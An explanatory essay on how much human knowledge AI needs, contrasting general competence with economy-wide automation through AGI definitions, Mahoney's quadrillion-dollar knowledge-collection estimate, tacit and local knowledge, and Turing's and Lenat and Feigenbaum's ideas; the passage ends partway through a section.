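# How Much Human Knowledge AI Needs: General Competence Compared with Automating the Whole Economy

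## General competence, economy-wide automation and the kinds of knowledge each may need

A bright eighteen-year-old who has just left school could learn bookkeeping, nursing or welding within a few years, but can't do any of them yet. She reads well, handles percentages, follows an argument and picks up a new card game in a few minutes. She doesn't know how to reconcile a ledger, when a patient who has just had surgery needs a doctor, or what a sound weld looks like while the metal is still liquid. Neither she nor anyone else will ever learn every trade in the economy.

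Research on artificial intelligence (AI) has long aimed at machines with abilities as broad as a person's, and many people now expect such machines to take over most paid work. The school leaver shows that these are different achievements. She already has general competence, which is the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks and learn new ones about as well as a capable adult. Economy-wide automation means that AI, with robots where needed, can perform nearly all paid tasks at least as well and as cheaply as people. This requires an AI system to know what the bookkeeper knows when it does the books, and likewise for every other trade. How AI would acquire that knowledge is open to dispute. Developers might have to gather it all beforehand, or a machine with the school leaver's abilities might learn each job as needed. The two routes could differ greatly in cost and time.

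### Where definitions of AGI divide

The broad goal is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but people often mean different things by the term. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), already compared two proposed tests. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel would accept a robot that enrolled at a university, took the classes and earned a degree. Such a robot could start without knowing the subject. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of the field, wanted machines that could do the jobs people do, which MIRI ranked as the more demanding test.

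François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. He argued that skill itself is not good evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. With unlimited recordings, a lookup table could master any video game by matching each new situation to the most similar one on record and returning the stored action. It would still be useless at anything else. Skill at chess does show intelligence in a person, because people have to learn chess with the same general ability they use for everything else, but a machine may have acquired the skill another way.

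Chollet's measure therefore accounts for what a system started with (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how much the test tasks differ from those it had seen. Suppose two systems keep books equally well, one after 200 practice ledgers and the other after two million. If they started with the same built-in knowledge, the measure scores the first far higher. The score also depends on the range of tasks considered. Chollet argues for the range that matters to humans, since no mind is equally good at every conceivable problem.

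ARC Prize, a competition that Chollet runs with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, has turned this into a definition of AGI as a system that matches human efficiency in learning. It rejects the ability to automate most economically valuable work as a measure of intelligence, though it grants that such automation is a useful goal. By this standard, a machine like the school leaver would qualify before any job training, but having absorbed every trade manual in print might not be enough. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, warns that the associated benchmark consists of one class of abstraction puzzle and may measure aptitude for those puzzles. This worry seems fair, because working out the rule behind a grid of coloured squares in a few minutes is quite different from learning nursing over three years.

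OpenAI's best-known definition of AGI fits the employee better than the school leaver. Its 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine with the school leaver's abilities and no training would not qualify. The definition does not specify how a system acquires its abilities, so one trained separately for each occupation would count just as much as a quick learner. It also requires less than economy-wide automation, since it covers "most" work instead of nearly all and sets no condition on price. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), a survey for IBM, relays two further doubts from researchers at Google DeepMind. One is whether an ability counts if legal or social obstacles prevent its deployment. The other is that OpenAI may not have meant to include manual work, given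 that it closed its robotics division in 2021.

OpenAI's wording has varied too. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to systems "generally smarter than humans", a phrase that doesn't mention work. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the company's newer principles focus more on the present and less on AGI.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) explicitly distinguishes the two goals. It defines AGI as a system whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least equal those of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten abilities, taken from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, and gives each a tenth of the total score. General knowledge is one of the ten, and others include reasoning, working memory, vision, and the ability to store new information for the long term. The definition deliberately excludes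 specialised economic know-how and doesn't require the combined knowledge of all educated people. The paper uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for something very close to economy-wide automation, a system that performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and more cheaply than people.

Their scores are a year old and no guide to the models of late 2026, but the pattern is instructive. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, received 57% overall. It earned nine of the ten points for general knowledge and all ten for reading and writing and for mathematics, and none for long-term storage. So the model already knew about as much as an educated adult, or more, and fell short in retaining anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a form of amnesia, and they warn that even a system scoring 90% would be badly impaired if storage stayed at zero. (Their full mark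 is a high bar in another way. It stands for someone who has mastered every tested area, which few school leavers have.)

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI for Goertzel's book, described "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically can in Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). He gave it even odds of arriving by 2028. A lower threshold would include machines that fail at things we expect of almost anyone, and a much higher one would exclude many people. "Full AGI" would cover the whole human range, including inventing new physics and writing great symphonies. To pass Legg's test for minimal AGI, a system must first reach typical human performance on every task in a large collection. A team with access to the system's inner workings then gets a month or two to find an ordinary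 cognitive task at which it still fails.

Legg also said in that episode that nobody expects a new employee to know everything on arrival, but the employee has to learn over time. The same applies to the school leaver, so the bar includes learning but not knowledge of any particular trade. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Legg co-wrote, takes the same view. It lists learning as one of ten faculties and proposes comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, which could include the eighteen-year-old. It adds that cognitive tests are no substitute for trying a system on the actual work before deploying it, so a perfect cognitive profile would not show that a machine could run a hospital pharmacy.

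Listeners can infer little about jobs from an announcement that AGI has arrived unless they know which definition the speaker is using. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that Legg has called such announcements premature. A machine could meet Chollet's or Legg's definition without yet being able to do a single skilled job. Conceivably, a system could also outperform people at most paid work after enormous training on each occupation, but still learn new things too slowly to meet Chollet's definition.

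### What a hospital pharmacist knows

Suppose the school leaver trains as a pharmacist and works in a hospital for several years. By then, her job draws on different kinds of knowledge, which an AI system would have to get from different sources.

| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | The pharmacist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level base | The common knowledge and skills of one educated adult before training for a particular job | Reading a chart, working out a percentage, knowing that frail people fall |
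| Occupational knowledge | What practitioners of one trade or profession share and outsiders lack | The antibiotic metronidazole strengthens the blood thinner warfarin; failing kidneys call for less gentamicin |
| Local knowledge | What people know only in a particular firm, place or relationship, and which often changes | This month's substitute for a drug in short supply; the surgeon who ignores messages but answers the phone |
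| Tacit knowledge | Know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words | The sense that a prescription is wrong, before she has found the error |
| Full stock of human knowledge | Everything that all living people know, with what they share counted once and what only a few know included | All of the above, together with what everyone else alive knows |

The base is the easiest to define because examiners have long tested for it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe general knowledge as what most well-educated people know or have at least come across. Their sample questions include what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, the net force on an object moving at constant velocity, and the aims of the Congress of Vienna. The base also includes the skills of reading, writing, calculating and reasoning.

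These kinds overlap, so adding them up would count some knowledge more than once. "Tacit" describes the form knowledge takes, while "occupational" and "local" describe who has it. The knack of getting an ageing dispensing machine working again is both local and tacit. An experienced pharmacist's sense that a patient isn't taking their tablets is occupational and tacit. The kinds also go out of date at different rates. The warfarin interaction will still be true in ten years, but the substitute drug may change next week, and a system that had memorised the old answer would then be wrong.

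Counting shared knowledge only once greatly reduces the total. Pharmacists all over the world know about warfarin and metronidazole, while perhaps four people know about the surgeon and the phone, yet each fact counts once. The stock is therefore large because of the many things that few people know, and the estimate by Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, depends heavily on how much of one person's knowledge others share.

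### How knowledge gets into a model

Estimates of this kind can be expressed in bits. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely hospital wards takes three bits, because three such questions are enough, and identifying one of 1,024 equally likely drugs takes ten. Learning that something with probability *p* is true supplies −log₂ *p* bits, so a fact supplies fewer bits if it was easy to guess. For example, someone who knows how the kidneys clear drugs from the blood gains fewer bits from a table of reduced doses for patients with kidney disease than someone who doesn't.

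A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Large models have hundreds of billions of them or more. What a model knows about warfarin, for example, is spread over many parameters, and each parameter plays a part in many pieces of knowledge, so an engineer can't look up an entry for warfarin as they could in a database.

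Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. To predict that a sentence about warfarin and metronidazole will end in "bleeding", the parameters have to come to reflect the interaction between the two drugs. The error can be measured in bits, so a model that gave the right token a one-in-eight chance has an error of three bits. Pretraining can teach only what the data contain or imply, which includes a great deal of pharmacology but probably nothing about the surgeon.

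Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts at a task instead of on examples. The model tries a task, such as repairing a program or completing a set of accounts, a scorer grades the result, and the algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. An RL environment is a simulated task with automatic scoring, built for this kind of practice. RL can teach know-how that no document spells out, if someone can build the task and the scoring. But a pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information, however long the attempt, and a model that never passes learns nothing from it.

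Both methods change the parameters, and both normally come before the model is put to use. What a user tells it afterwards enters the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. In Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg compared that window to a person's working memory and the parameters to the slowly changing connections of the cortex. He said models lack an intermediate way to learn a specific thing quickly and still remember it the next day. The pharmacist learned about the surgeon in that way.

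### Three positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what AI needs before it can do most work. The main positions are these:

- AI must acquire the full stock of human knowledge, including the large part that nobody has written down.
- A human-level base and the ability to learn are enough, because AI systems can learn each job by doing it and then pool what their many copies have learned.
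- Written knowledge from pretraining, together with training skill by skill in RL environments, is enough, even if AI never learns on the job as people do.

The three positions differ on whether a model can keep its ability to reason while giving up most of its stored facts. If it can't, a small and cheap base model may not be possible. They also differ on whether AI systems can make lasting improvements from experience at work, and whether what one copy learns in one hospital is useful to a copy in another. A third question is how much of a job like the pharmacist's can't be learned from either written sources or exercises that a developer could score. Models with more knowledge of pharmacology than most doctors have not taken over most pharmacy work, and the three positions may also differ on whether missing knowledge is the reason.

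## The case that the whole stock of human knowledge must be collected

Matt Mahoney, a compression specialist, estimated in 2013 that automating human labour could cost $1 quadrillion (a thousand trillion dollars), and he stood by that figure in *The Future of AI* (2025). Most of the money would pay for collecting one gigabit (10⁹ bits) of knowledge from each person, at the speed people can speak or type. Mahoney suggested that the need to collect this knowledge might be obvious by now, since three years of AI had yet to noticeably affect the job market, although that could have other causes.

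### Why one human-level machine would not be enough

Mahoney expected early on that machines would learn from text. In 1999 he proposed that text prediction is all a machine needs to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. According to *Matt Mahoney's Home Page*, he took his doctorate at Florida Tech in 2003 and later worked as a chief scientist on data compression. Compression is closely related to prediction, because a program that predicts the next character well needs few bits to record it. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* he wrote that typing in knowledge by hand had failed because it took enormous effort, and gave the example of Cyc, a project that had spent 22 years on it.

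Mahoney thought a single intelligence would need a modest amount of text. *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, an early page on his thesis work, gives a range of 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ characters of training text for solving "the AI problem". The top of that range is about ten times the language he thought a person takes in over a lifetime. Developers have since used trillions of tokens, hundreds of times his upper figure, so he was too optimistic about how efficiently machines would learn. He has said that his quadrillion-dollar estimate covers several billion human-level intelligences, because the economy runs on billions of people who know different things. He could therefore accept that a machine like the school leaver would be fairly cheap and still expect automating the whole economy to be ruinously expensive.

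Mahoney's 2008 design follows from this. He proposed a global network of narrow specialists, human and machine, with an index that would pass each message to whoever knew about its subject. The network as a whole would have to know everything, but no single machine in it would. In 2011 he told other developers that their task was like designing the first versions of the Web's basic formats, which he said had taken one person six weeks, while supplying the knowledge and the computers would be like building the rest of the Web. People would contribute because good information earned them a reputation, which would let them charge advertisers for a higher ranking.

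### Reconstructing the sum

Mahoney's inputs are enough to rebuild the main part of the estimate. The reconstruction below, which may differ from his own 2013 calculation, treats the whole quadrillion as the cost of collecting knowledge.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of speech | 150 words a minute, at about six characters a word with the space | 15 characters a second |
| Information in speech | 15 characters a second, at one bit per character | 15 bits a second |
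| Time for one person | 10⁹ bits ÷ 15 bits a second | About 18,500 hours |
| Time for everyone | 18,500 hours × 8 billion people | About 1.5 × 10¹⁴ hours |
| Implied pay | $1 quadrillion ÷ 1.5 × 10¹⁴ hours | About $7 an hour |

Each person, children included, would have to talk full-time for about nine years. Seven dollars an hour is a believable average for the whole world, which suggests the reconstruction is close to what Mahoney had in mind.

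The estimate of one bit per character comes from the information theorist Claude Shannon, who in 1950 asked people to guess a text one character at a time. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry about 4.75 bits. Shannon's subjects guessed so well that he estimated the true figure at 0.6 to 1.3 bits, and Mahoney settled on about one after simulating the guessing game. Shannon's range gives a time per person of about 14,000 to 31,000 hours. Typing at 40 words a minute would nearly quadruple that time.

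Some of those bits carry no knowledge. Mahoney noted that if there are a thousand ways to word the same idea, the choice among them takes about ten bits. This would lengthen the interviews somewhat, since a hundred-character sentence might then contain 90 useful bits instead of 100. Such corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about how much people know and how much of that knowledge they share.

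### How much one person knows

The figure of 10⁹ bits comes from a 1986 study by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, *How Much Do People Remember?*, which used measured rates of learning and forgetting. In one kind of test, people read a passage and then tried to supply missing words. They guessed better than people who hadn't read it, and Landauer converted the improvement into bits. He divided this by the reading time and found that information enters memory at roughly two bits a second. Tests with pictures and music gave similar results. Someone who learned at that rate during every waking hour for 70 years would take in about 3 × 10⁹ bits, and forgetting would reduce the total to around 10⁹.

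That is 125 megabytes, or about three minutes of high-definition video. It measures only what a person retains beyond what they could have guessed, which helps explain why it seems so little for a lifetime.

Mahoney had two other reasons for thinking the number about right. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that a machine with 10⁹ bits of memory would pass his test within 50 years. Mahoney also estimated that people read, hear, write and speak about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime, which at one bit per character is again 10⁹ bits. *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, by the organisers of the Hutter Prize for compressing text, similarly equates a gigabyte of Wikipedia with the non-visual knowledge of an average adult. Neither of Mahoney's reasons adds much to Landauer's argument, since Turing didn't explain his figure and people forget most of the language they take in.

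Later work suggests that Landauer's tests may have missed some of what people remember. In 2008 the psychologist Timothy Brady and colleagues showed people 2,500 pictures of objects for about three seconds each, then paired each old picture with a new one and asked which they had seen. People chose correctly about nine times in ten, even when the new picture showed the same object in a slightly different state, so they had evidently stored a good deal of visual detail.

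Counting synapses, the connections between brain cells, gives much larger numbers. *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks* gives the brain 10¹⁵ synapses and cites an estimate of about five bits for each, for a total of five million times Landauer's figure. AI Impacts, in *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015), put the brain's contents at 10 to 100 terabytes, at least 80,000 times Landauer's figure.

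Mahoney (2009), in a mailing-list thread on the Jaguar supercomputer, admitted that he couldn't explain the whole gap. He suggested that the brain may keep spare copies in case cells fail, that it may need thousands of cells to produce one smooth movement, and that Landauer's tests leave out low-level perceptual learning, such as how to detect an edge. He also cited a simple model of memory that holds only about 0.15 bits per synapse, but the remaining gap is still a factor of 150,000.

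Landauer's figure is nevertheless the better one for Mahoney's purpose, because the brain's storage capacity doesn't tell us how much it holds. Dictating even ten terabytes at 15 bits a second would take 170,000 years, so if the brain does hold that much, most of it must have come in through the senses or be redundant. Things like edge detection are also common to nearly everyone, so a developer would need to capture them only once. Manual trades are a harder case, because a welder's ability to judge molten metal by sight may involve far more information than the welder could describe, and Landauer's tests wouldn't have detected it.

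A machine would probably need only part of the 10⁹ bits to do a person's job. Mahoney's figure is the number of yes-or-no answers it would take to pick out one person's behaviour from everything a brain might do. In the 2009 thread he conceded that fewer would do for anyone who wanted a brain but not a copy of a particular one. The pharmacist's 10⁹ bits include her memories of her grandmother's kitchen, the plots of films and the faces of everyone at her school, none of which an employer pays for. I would be surprised if half of what people remember had any bearing on their jobs, though I know of no study that has measured the proportion.

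### How much of it other people know too

Mahoney's total also depends on how many people know each thing. The full stock counts shared knowledge once, so a piece that *k* people know adds 1/*k* for each of them. For example, four people know about the surgeon and the phone, so that piece adds a quarter for each. The full stock is therefore the number of people, times the bits each one knows, times the average of 1/*k* over everything a typical person knows.

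Suppose at least a million people share 99% of what each person knows, and the remaining 1% is unique to that person. The shared part then adds almost nothing to the total cost, and it makes almost no difference whether a thousand or a million people know about warfarin. Interview time falls from 18,500 hours per person to 185, and the cost falls from $1 quadrillion to about $10 trillion. If 10% were unique to each person, the cost would be $100 trillion. If 1% were unique and another 4% were shared by groups of ten, it would be $14 trillion.

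These savings depend on collectors not asking for the same knowledge twice. Mahoney pointed out in 2011 that a computer can compress many similar messages to store them in little space, but people still have to spend time on each one. An interviewer who already had the common knowledge could ask only about the rest. Language models make this much more practical than it was in 2013, since a pharmacist doesn't need to explain pharmacology to a model already trained on it.

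Nobody seems to have measured the overlap directly, and the indirect evidence is weak. The subjects in Shannon's experiment could predict most of what strangers had written, in both novels and technical manuals, which shows that people have a great deal in common. But much of what they shared was spelling, grammar and common sense, and the experiment can't measure what people know but never write.

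School is one source of overlap, but twelve years at about 1,000 hours a year, with Landauer's two bits a second, would supply less than a tenth of 10⁹ bits. People also learn many of the same things outside school, such as songs, news and how objects fall. Still, they spend much of their lives in homes, streets and workplaces where only a few others learn the same things. The 99% figure is a guess, and the true figure could be much lower if every memory counts.

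Only a small part of the knowledge that matters at work may be unique to one person. Most of what a person alone knows is private, like what they were thinking on a train last Tuesday. Firms also have good reason to avoid depending on what only one employee knows, because employees fall ill and leave. When one leaves, the handover usually takes days or weeks. This is some evidence that little of the knowledge a job requires is unique to the person doing it, although successors often discover later what the handover missed.

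### Reading and watching in bulk

Ben Goertzel, who led the open-source AGI project OpenCog, replied sharply to Mahoney's speed limit. In their mailing-list exchange, *The future of AGI* (Mahoney and Goertzel, 2019), Mahoney recalled that OpenCog had promised in its 2011 timeline to reach human-level AGI by 2019–2021. He said the project had no knowledge base and investors had lost interest. He divided AGI into hardware, software and knowledge, and argued that Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, helps only with hardware, while people can pass on knowledge no faster than about 150 words a minute.

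Goertzel answered that this "obviously makes no sense". He said face recognition systems had learned much faster than that by processing many photographs at once. Once machines understood language well enough, he argued, they would learn by reading the Web, without anyone typing in knowledge for them. He also thought that AI would need at most the knowledge of all 7 billion people to start improving itself, and that Mahoney underrated the value of better algorithms.

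Language models have since proved Goertzel right about reading. A trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion words, which would take one person about 9,500 years to say without a break. Developers now train models on many times that amount in months. The resulting models cover most of what an educated adult knows, as GPT-5's general knowledge score already showed in 2025.

Mahoney's limit still held in one respect, because people had written nearly all that text at typing speed, over decades. They did it for their own reasons and mostly without charging AI developers, so training budgets don't include the cost of writing it. Reading in bulk avoids the limit only for knowledge that someone has already written down. Photographs are a better counterexample, because a camera records a face in a fraction of a second without anyone describing it.

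The text that models have read is also small compared with Mahoney's stock. Ten trillion tokens, at four characters each and one bit per character, contain at most 4 × 10¹³ bits. Even if only 1% of each person's knowledge is unique to them, the stock is 8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or 2,000 times as much. This ratio may overstate how much of the knowledge models need is missing, because people tend to write down what they expect to be useful to others, and what they leave out includes their passing thoughts.

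Reading may also not help models learn things that nobody knows yet. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) raised the possibility that progress would slow if models had to run experiments or act in the world to improve. The post reported no sign of a slowdown by November 2025, citing measurements by the evaluator METR that showed the length of tasks models could complete growing faster in recent years. But METR had mostly tested software engineering, where a model can run a program and immediately check whether it works. The post left open whether the trend would extend to jobs that involve physical work or collecting data from the physical world.

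An argument in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* has held up unevenly for the same reason. The article contrasts chess, where better algorithms and more computing power always help, with translating a document, inventing a technology or running an organisation, which it argues need knowledge at least as much as computing power. Translation did need knowledge, but models learned it from the enormous amounts of text people had already published in many languages. Running an organisation depends far more on knowledge that isn't in any public text.

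### What people know and cannot say

Mahoney's interviewers would miss some knowledge however long they stayed. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that we can recognise a face among a thousand, or even a million, but usually can't say how. Mahoney himself made a similar point, listing swimming, recognising a person's face and recognising a new smell as things people can learn only without words.

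Face recognition was also Goertzel's example of a skill that machines had learned from large numbers of photographs. People only had to label the pictures, without explaining how they recognise a face. So tacit knowledge can be easy to collect if someone can record enough examples of people using it. Machines might learn the pharmacist's sense that a prescription is wrong in the same way, from a few million prescriptions and a record of which ones pharmacists queried. Learning a welder's skill would require video, readings from the torch and perhaps a robot to practise with, and far fewer recordings of welding exist than photographs of faces.

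Economists have found signs that a lot of productive knowledge is of this kind. César Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann proposed in 2009 that a country's exports reveal what its people know how to do. A country that exports many different goods, including some few others can make, probably has a wide range of capabilities. They found that their measure of economic complexity tracks national income, and that countries with more complexity than their income would suggest tend to grow faster later. Engineers in poorer countries can read much the same textbooks as engineers in rich ones, so they must lack something else. Part of it is surely know-how, but capital, roads and reliable courts matter too, and the effects of each are hard to separate using export figures.

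Hidalgo later coined "personbyte" for the most that one person can know. A product that takes more than one personbyte to make needs a team, and the team has to learn to work together. The economist Benjamin Jones found a similar limit among inventors in a 2009 study of what he called the burden of knowledge. Over time, inventors became older at their first invention, more specialised, and more likely to work in teams, as one would expect if each generation has more to learn before it can add anything.

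This research supports Mahoney's view that the economy's knowledge is far larger than any one person's, but gives less support to the idea that the same limit would hold back machines. A single model can already hold the textbook knowledge of hundreds of professions and doesn't need to spend 30 years learning before it can contribute. Some of what a team knows is how to coordinate people who each understand only their own part, and a machine that understood every part might not need that knowledge.

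Carl Benedikt Frey, who directs a programme on the future of work at Oxford, sees the history of manufacturing as evidence that know-how is hard to transfer. In Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?*, he describes how Italy, Germany, the Soviet Union and other countries sent delegations to study Henry Ford's factories. They wanted to learn about the order of operations, the tools, and the way workers solved everyday problems, which no blueprint contained. Rivals found Toyota's production system hard to copy for similar reasons. Frey adds that if knowledge travelled easily, whole industries would not cluster in places like Silicon Valley and the City of London.

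The delegations fit the quadrillion-dollar estimate poorly, though. They went because they expected to learn a good deal by watching, and a few dozen visitors could learn that much without interviewing every worker on the line. Frey's cases show that someone has to go and look, but not that this must take 18,500 hours per person.

### Knowledge that changes and belongs to someone

Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an argument against central planning, gives the classic account of why nobody can gather all of an economy's knowledge in one place. Hayek granted that a committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but said the economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail empty or half-empty. The shipper has to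 know which ships have room this week, and that information is worthless by next week.

Mahoney priced a single collection, but local knowledge would have to be collected repeatedly. If each person had 185 hours' worth of unique knowledge and half of it went out of date every year, each would have to spend more than two working weeks a year updating the record. Over time, the cost of these updates could exceed that of the original collection. The cheapest way to keep the record current would probably be to have the system present during the work, so that it receives information about the substitute drug when the pharmacist does.

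Hayek's own conclusion also counts against part of Mahoney's case. Hayek argued that an economy can use all this scattered knowledge without anyone collecting it, because prices convey the essential information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. By the same reasoning, a system that ran a hospital pharmacy in Leeds would need to know about its own suppliers, but not what its counterpart in Lagos knew about suppliers there.

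Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig reconsider Hayek's problem for an economy with powerful AI in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). They argue that AI can make explicit records of local knowledge that was previously tacit and "inalienable", meaning that its holder couldn't hand it over or sell it separately from their own labour. They also expect AI to help people combine and interpret more information. Both changes would affect who is best placed to make decisions, within firms and in society at large. If they are right, it could become possible, though expensive, to centralise much of the knowledge that Hayek thought could not be centralised.

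The people who have this knowledge may not want to share it. Frey considers the suggestion that firms could record what is missing by putting cameras, microphones and sensors everywhere. He objects that this assumes people will keep talking openly while being recorded, and that recording everything would conflict with European privacy law. Workers have a further reason to keep quiet if they suspect the recordings will train their replacements.

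Suppose a technician is the only person who can get a hospital's old dispensing machine working again. At $7 an hour, 185 hours of explanation would cost about $1,300. If the technician earns $40,000 a year and expects to lose the job five years early as a result, they would give up $200,000 in wages, so they would be foolish to accept. Mahoney's network was meant to reward people for sharing, but an ordinary hourly wage doesn't account for the income they could lose. Even if he greatly overestimates the quantity of knowledge, his price may be far too low for knowledge that protects someone's income.

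Employers can get round some of this resistance. They already hold years of emails, repair logs, support tickets and earlier versions of documents, and they can make record-keeping part of the job. A hospital's own files may contain enough about the dispensing machine for a capable system to work out the rest by trial and error. But firms will often keep such records from AI developers and competitors, since the records may be part of their competitive advantage. A system working inside the firm could then use knowledge that never reaches the training data for the next general model.

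A narrower version of Mahoney's argument remains. To do a job fully, an AI system needs the local and tacit knowledge that the job depends on, but not everything that 8 billion people know. Much of that local and tacit knowledge is missing from any text a developer can buy or download, so someone has to obtain it, keep it up to date and overcome the reluctance of the people who have it. Nothing in the argument implies that this must happen before the system starts work.

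## The case that a human-level base and the ability to learn are enough

Employers hire trainees for their ability to learn a job, and some AI researchers would judge a machine in the same way. Their argument has four steps:

1. Every expert began with roughly the common knowledge and skills that other adults have.
2. The ability that lets a person learn pharmacy would also have let them learn bookkeeping or law.
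3. A machine with the same base and the same ability could therefore learn any job when someone needed it done.
4. Developers can copy software, so once one machine has learned a job, the others don't have to.

Copying trained machines could greatly reduce the training needed. Suppose the economy has 1,000 occupations and each takes five years to learn. Training one machine per occupation would take 5,000 machine-years, and the machines could all train at the same time. The world has more than three billion workers, so human training takes billions of years even if each person trains for only one. Copies would still have to learn local knowledge wherever they worked. A month in each of 100 million workplaces comes to about eight million years, far more than the occupational training but less than 1% of the human total.

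But besides a base and the ability to learn, experts needed teachers, tools, a body, years of practice, and employers who tolerated their early mistakes. A machine would need these too, or substitutes for them.

### Turing's child machine

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which introduced the Turing test, contains an early version of the argument. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity then ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favoured the low end and thought that most of the space held visual impressions. He expected a machine to need at most 10⁹ bits for the test, the figure Mahoney cited, at least against a blind opponent. That is half the capacity he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The much later *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* allows up to about 10¹¹ bits for everything a brain has learned, a hundred times Turing's 10⁹.

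Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people might write such a program by hand in fifty years if they threw nothing away. (At that rate they would write 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, assuming they worked every day of the year.) He wanted a faster method, so he suggested building a machine with the mind of a child and then educating it.

Turing reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that the newborn mind was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that a machine like it would be easy to program. Educating the machine might then take about as much work as educating a child. An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Evolution had done something similar, but an experimenter who could trace a weakness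 to its cause wouldn't have to wait for a random mutation to fix it.

Turing also saw that rewards and punishments alone teach little. A pupil who receives nothing else gets at most one bit of information from each, as with a pass-or-fail score in RL. A child learning a poem this way would have to guess the words and be punished for every wrong guess. Turing therefore wanted the machine to take instructions in some language as well. He had taught one child machine a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to count it a success.

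Developers of language models later did something like this, using a fairly simple learning program and a great deal of text. Turing's guess about the amount of education was far too low. Mahoney estimated that a person takes in about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime, which is about 250 million tokens at four characters a token. A model trained on ten trillion tokens has therefore been trained on 40,000 lifetimes' worth. Turing was also aiming only for a machine that could pass as one adult, who may not know how to do specialist work such as dispensing medicines.

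### The thresholds of knowledge

Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum thought a learner had to start with some knowledge. Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules obtained from human specialists. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987, revised 1991), he and Lenat argued that a program performs a difficult task well mainly because of what it knows about that task.

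One of their examples was Dendral, a program that works out the structure of molecules. For a compound with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Rules about how atoms bond reduced these to 14,715,814, and further chemical knowledge reduced them to about a million. Adding rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance measurements left a single candidate, so Dendral didn't need a clever search method.

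They drew a curve of performance against knowledge and marked three thresholds on it. The pharmacist's case shows what each would mean in practice.

| Threshold | What the system can do there | The pharmacist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | State the problem properly | Knows what a prescription is and what could be wrong with one |
| Competent | Perform like an ordinary practitioner | Catches the common interactions and wrong doses |
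| Total expert | Handle almost all the rare cases too | Recognises a reaction that most pharmacists never see |

Up to the competent level, each new piece of knowledge adds more than the one before. After that, new pieces still help but matter less often, and beyond the total expert level they have no known bearing on the task. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that many useful tasks were narrow enough for 50 to 1,000 rules to reach competence, and that as many again would go much of the way to total expertise. Experts couldn't just list these rules. Most of the rules came from experts correcting a draft system's mistakes, so the system improved with experience only because people did the learning for it.

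Expert systems also failed badly outside their specialty. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin-disease program diagnosing measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. They also described a factory where someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would realise that the machine can still handle large parts but that small ones might fall through. A scheduling program that records only whether each machine is working couldn't make that adjustment. Such failures led to their Breadth Hypothesis, that intelligent behaviour in unexpected situations often requires general knowledge or an analogy from some distant subject. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit might think of leaks in water pipes, or try hitting the circuit.

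They estimated that the knowledge everyone shares amounts to about a million frames, where a frame is a bundle of facts about one thing. One estimate assumed 30,000 encyclopedia articles with 30 frames each, or 900,000 frames. Another, from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, assumed that people form four new long-term memories an hour until adulthood, or about 800,000. They guessed that a machine would need 20% to 50% of the million frames, because people soon give up on a listener who misses too many references.

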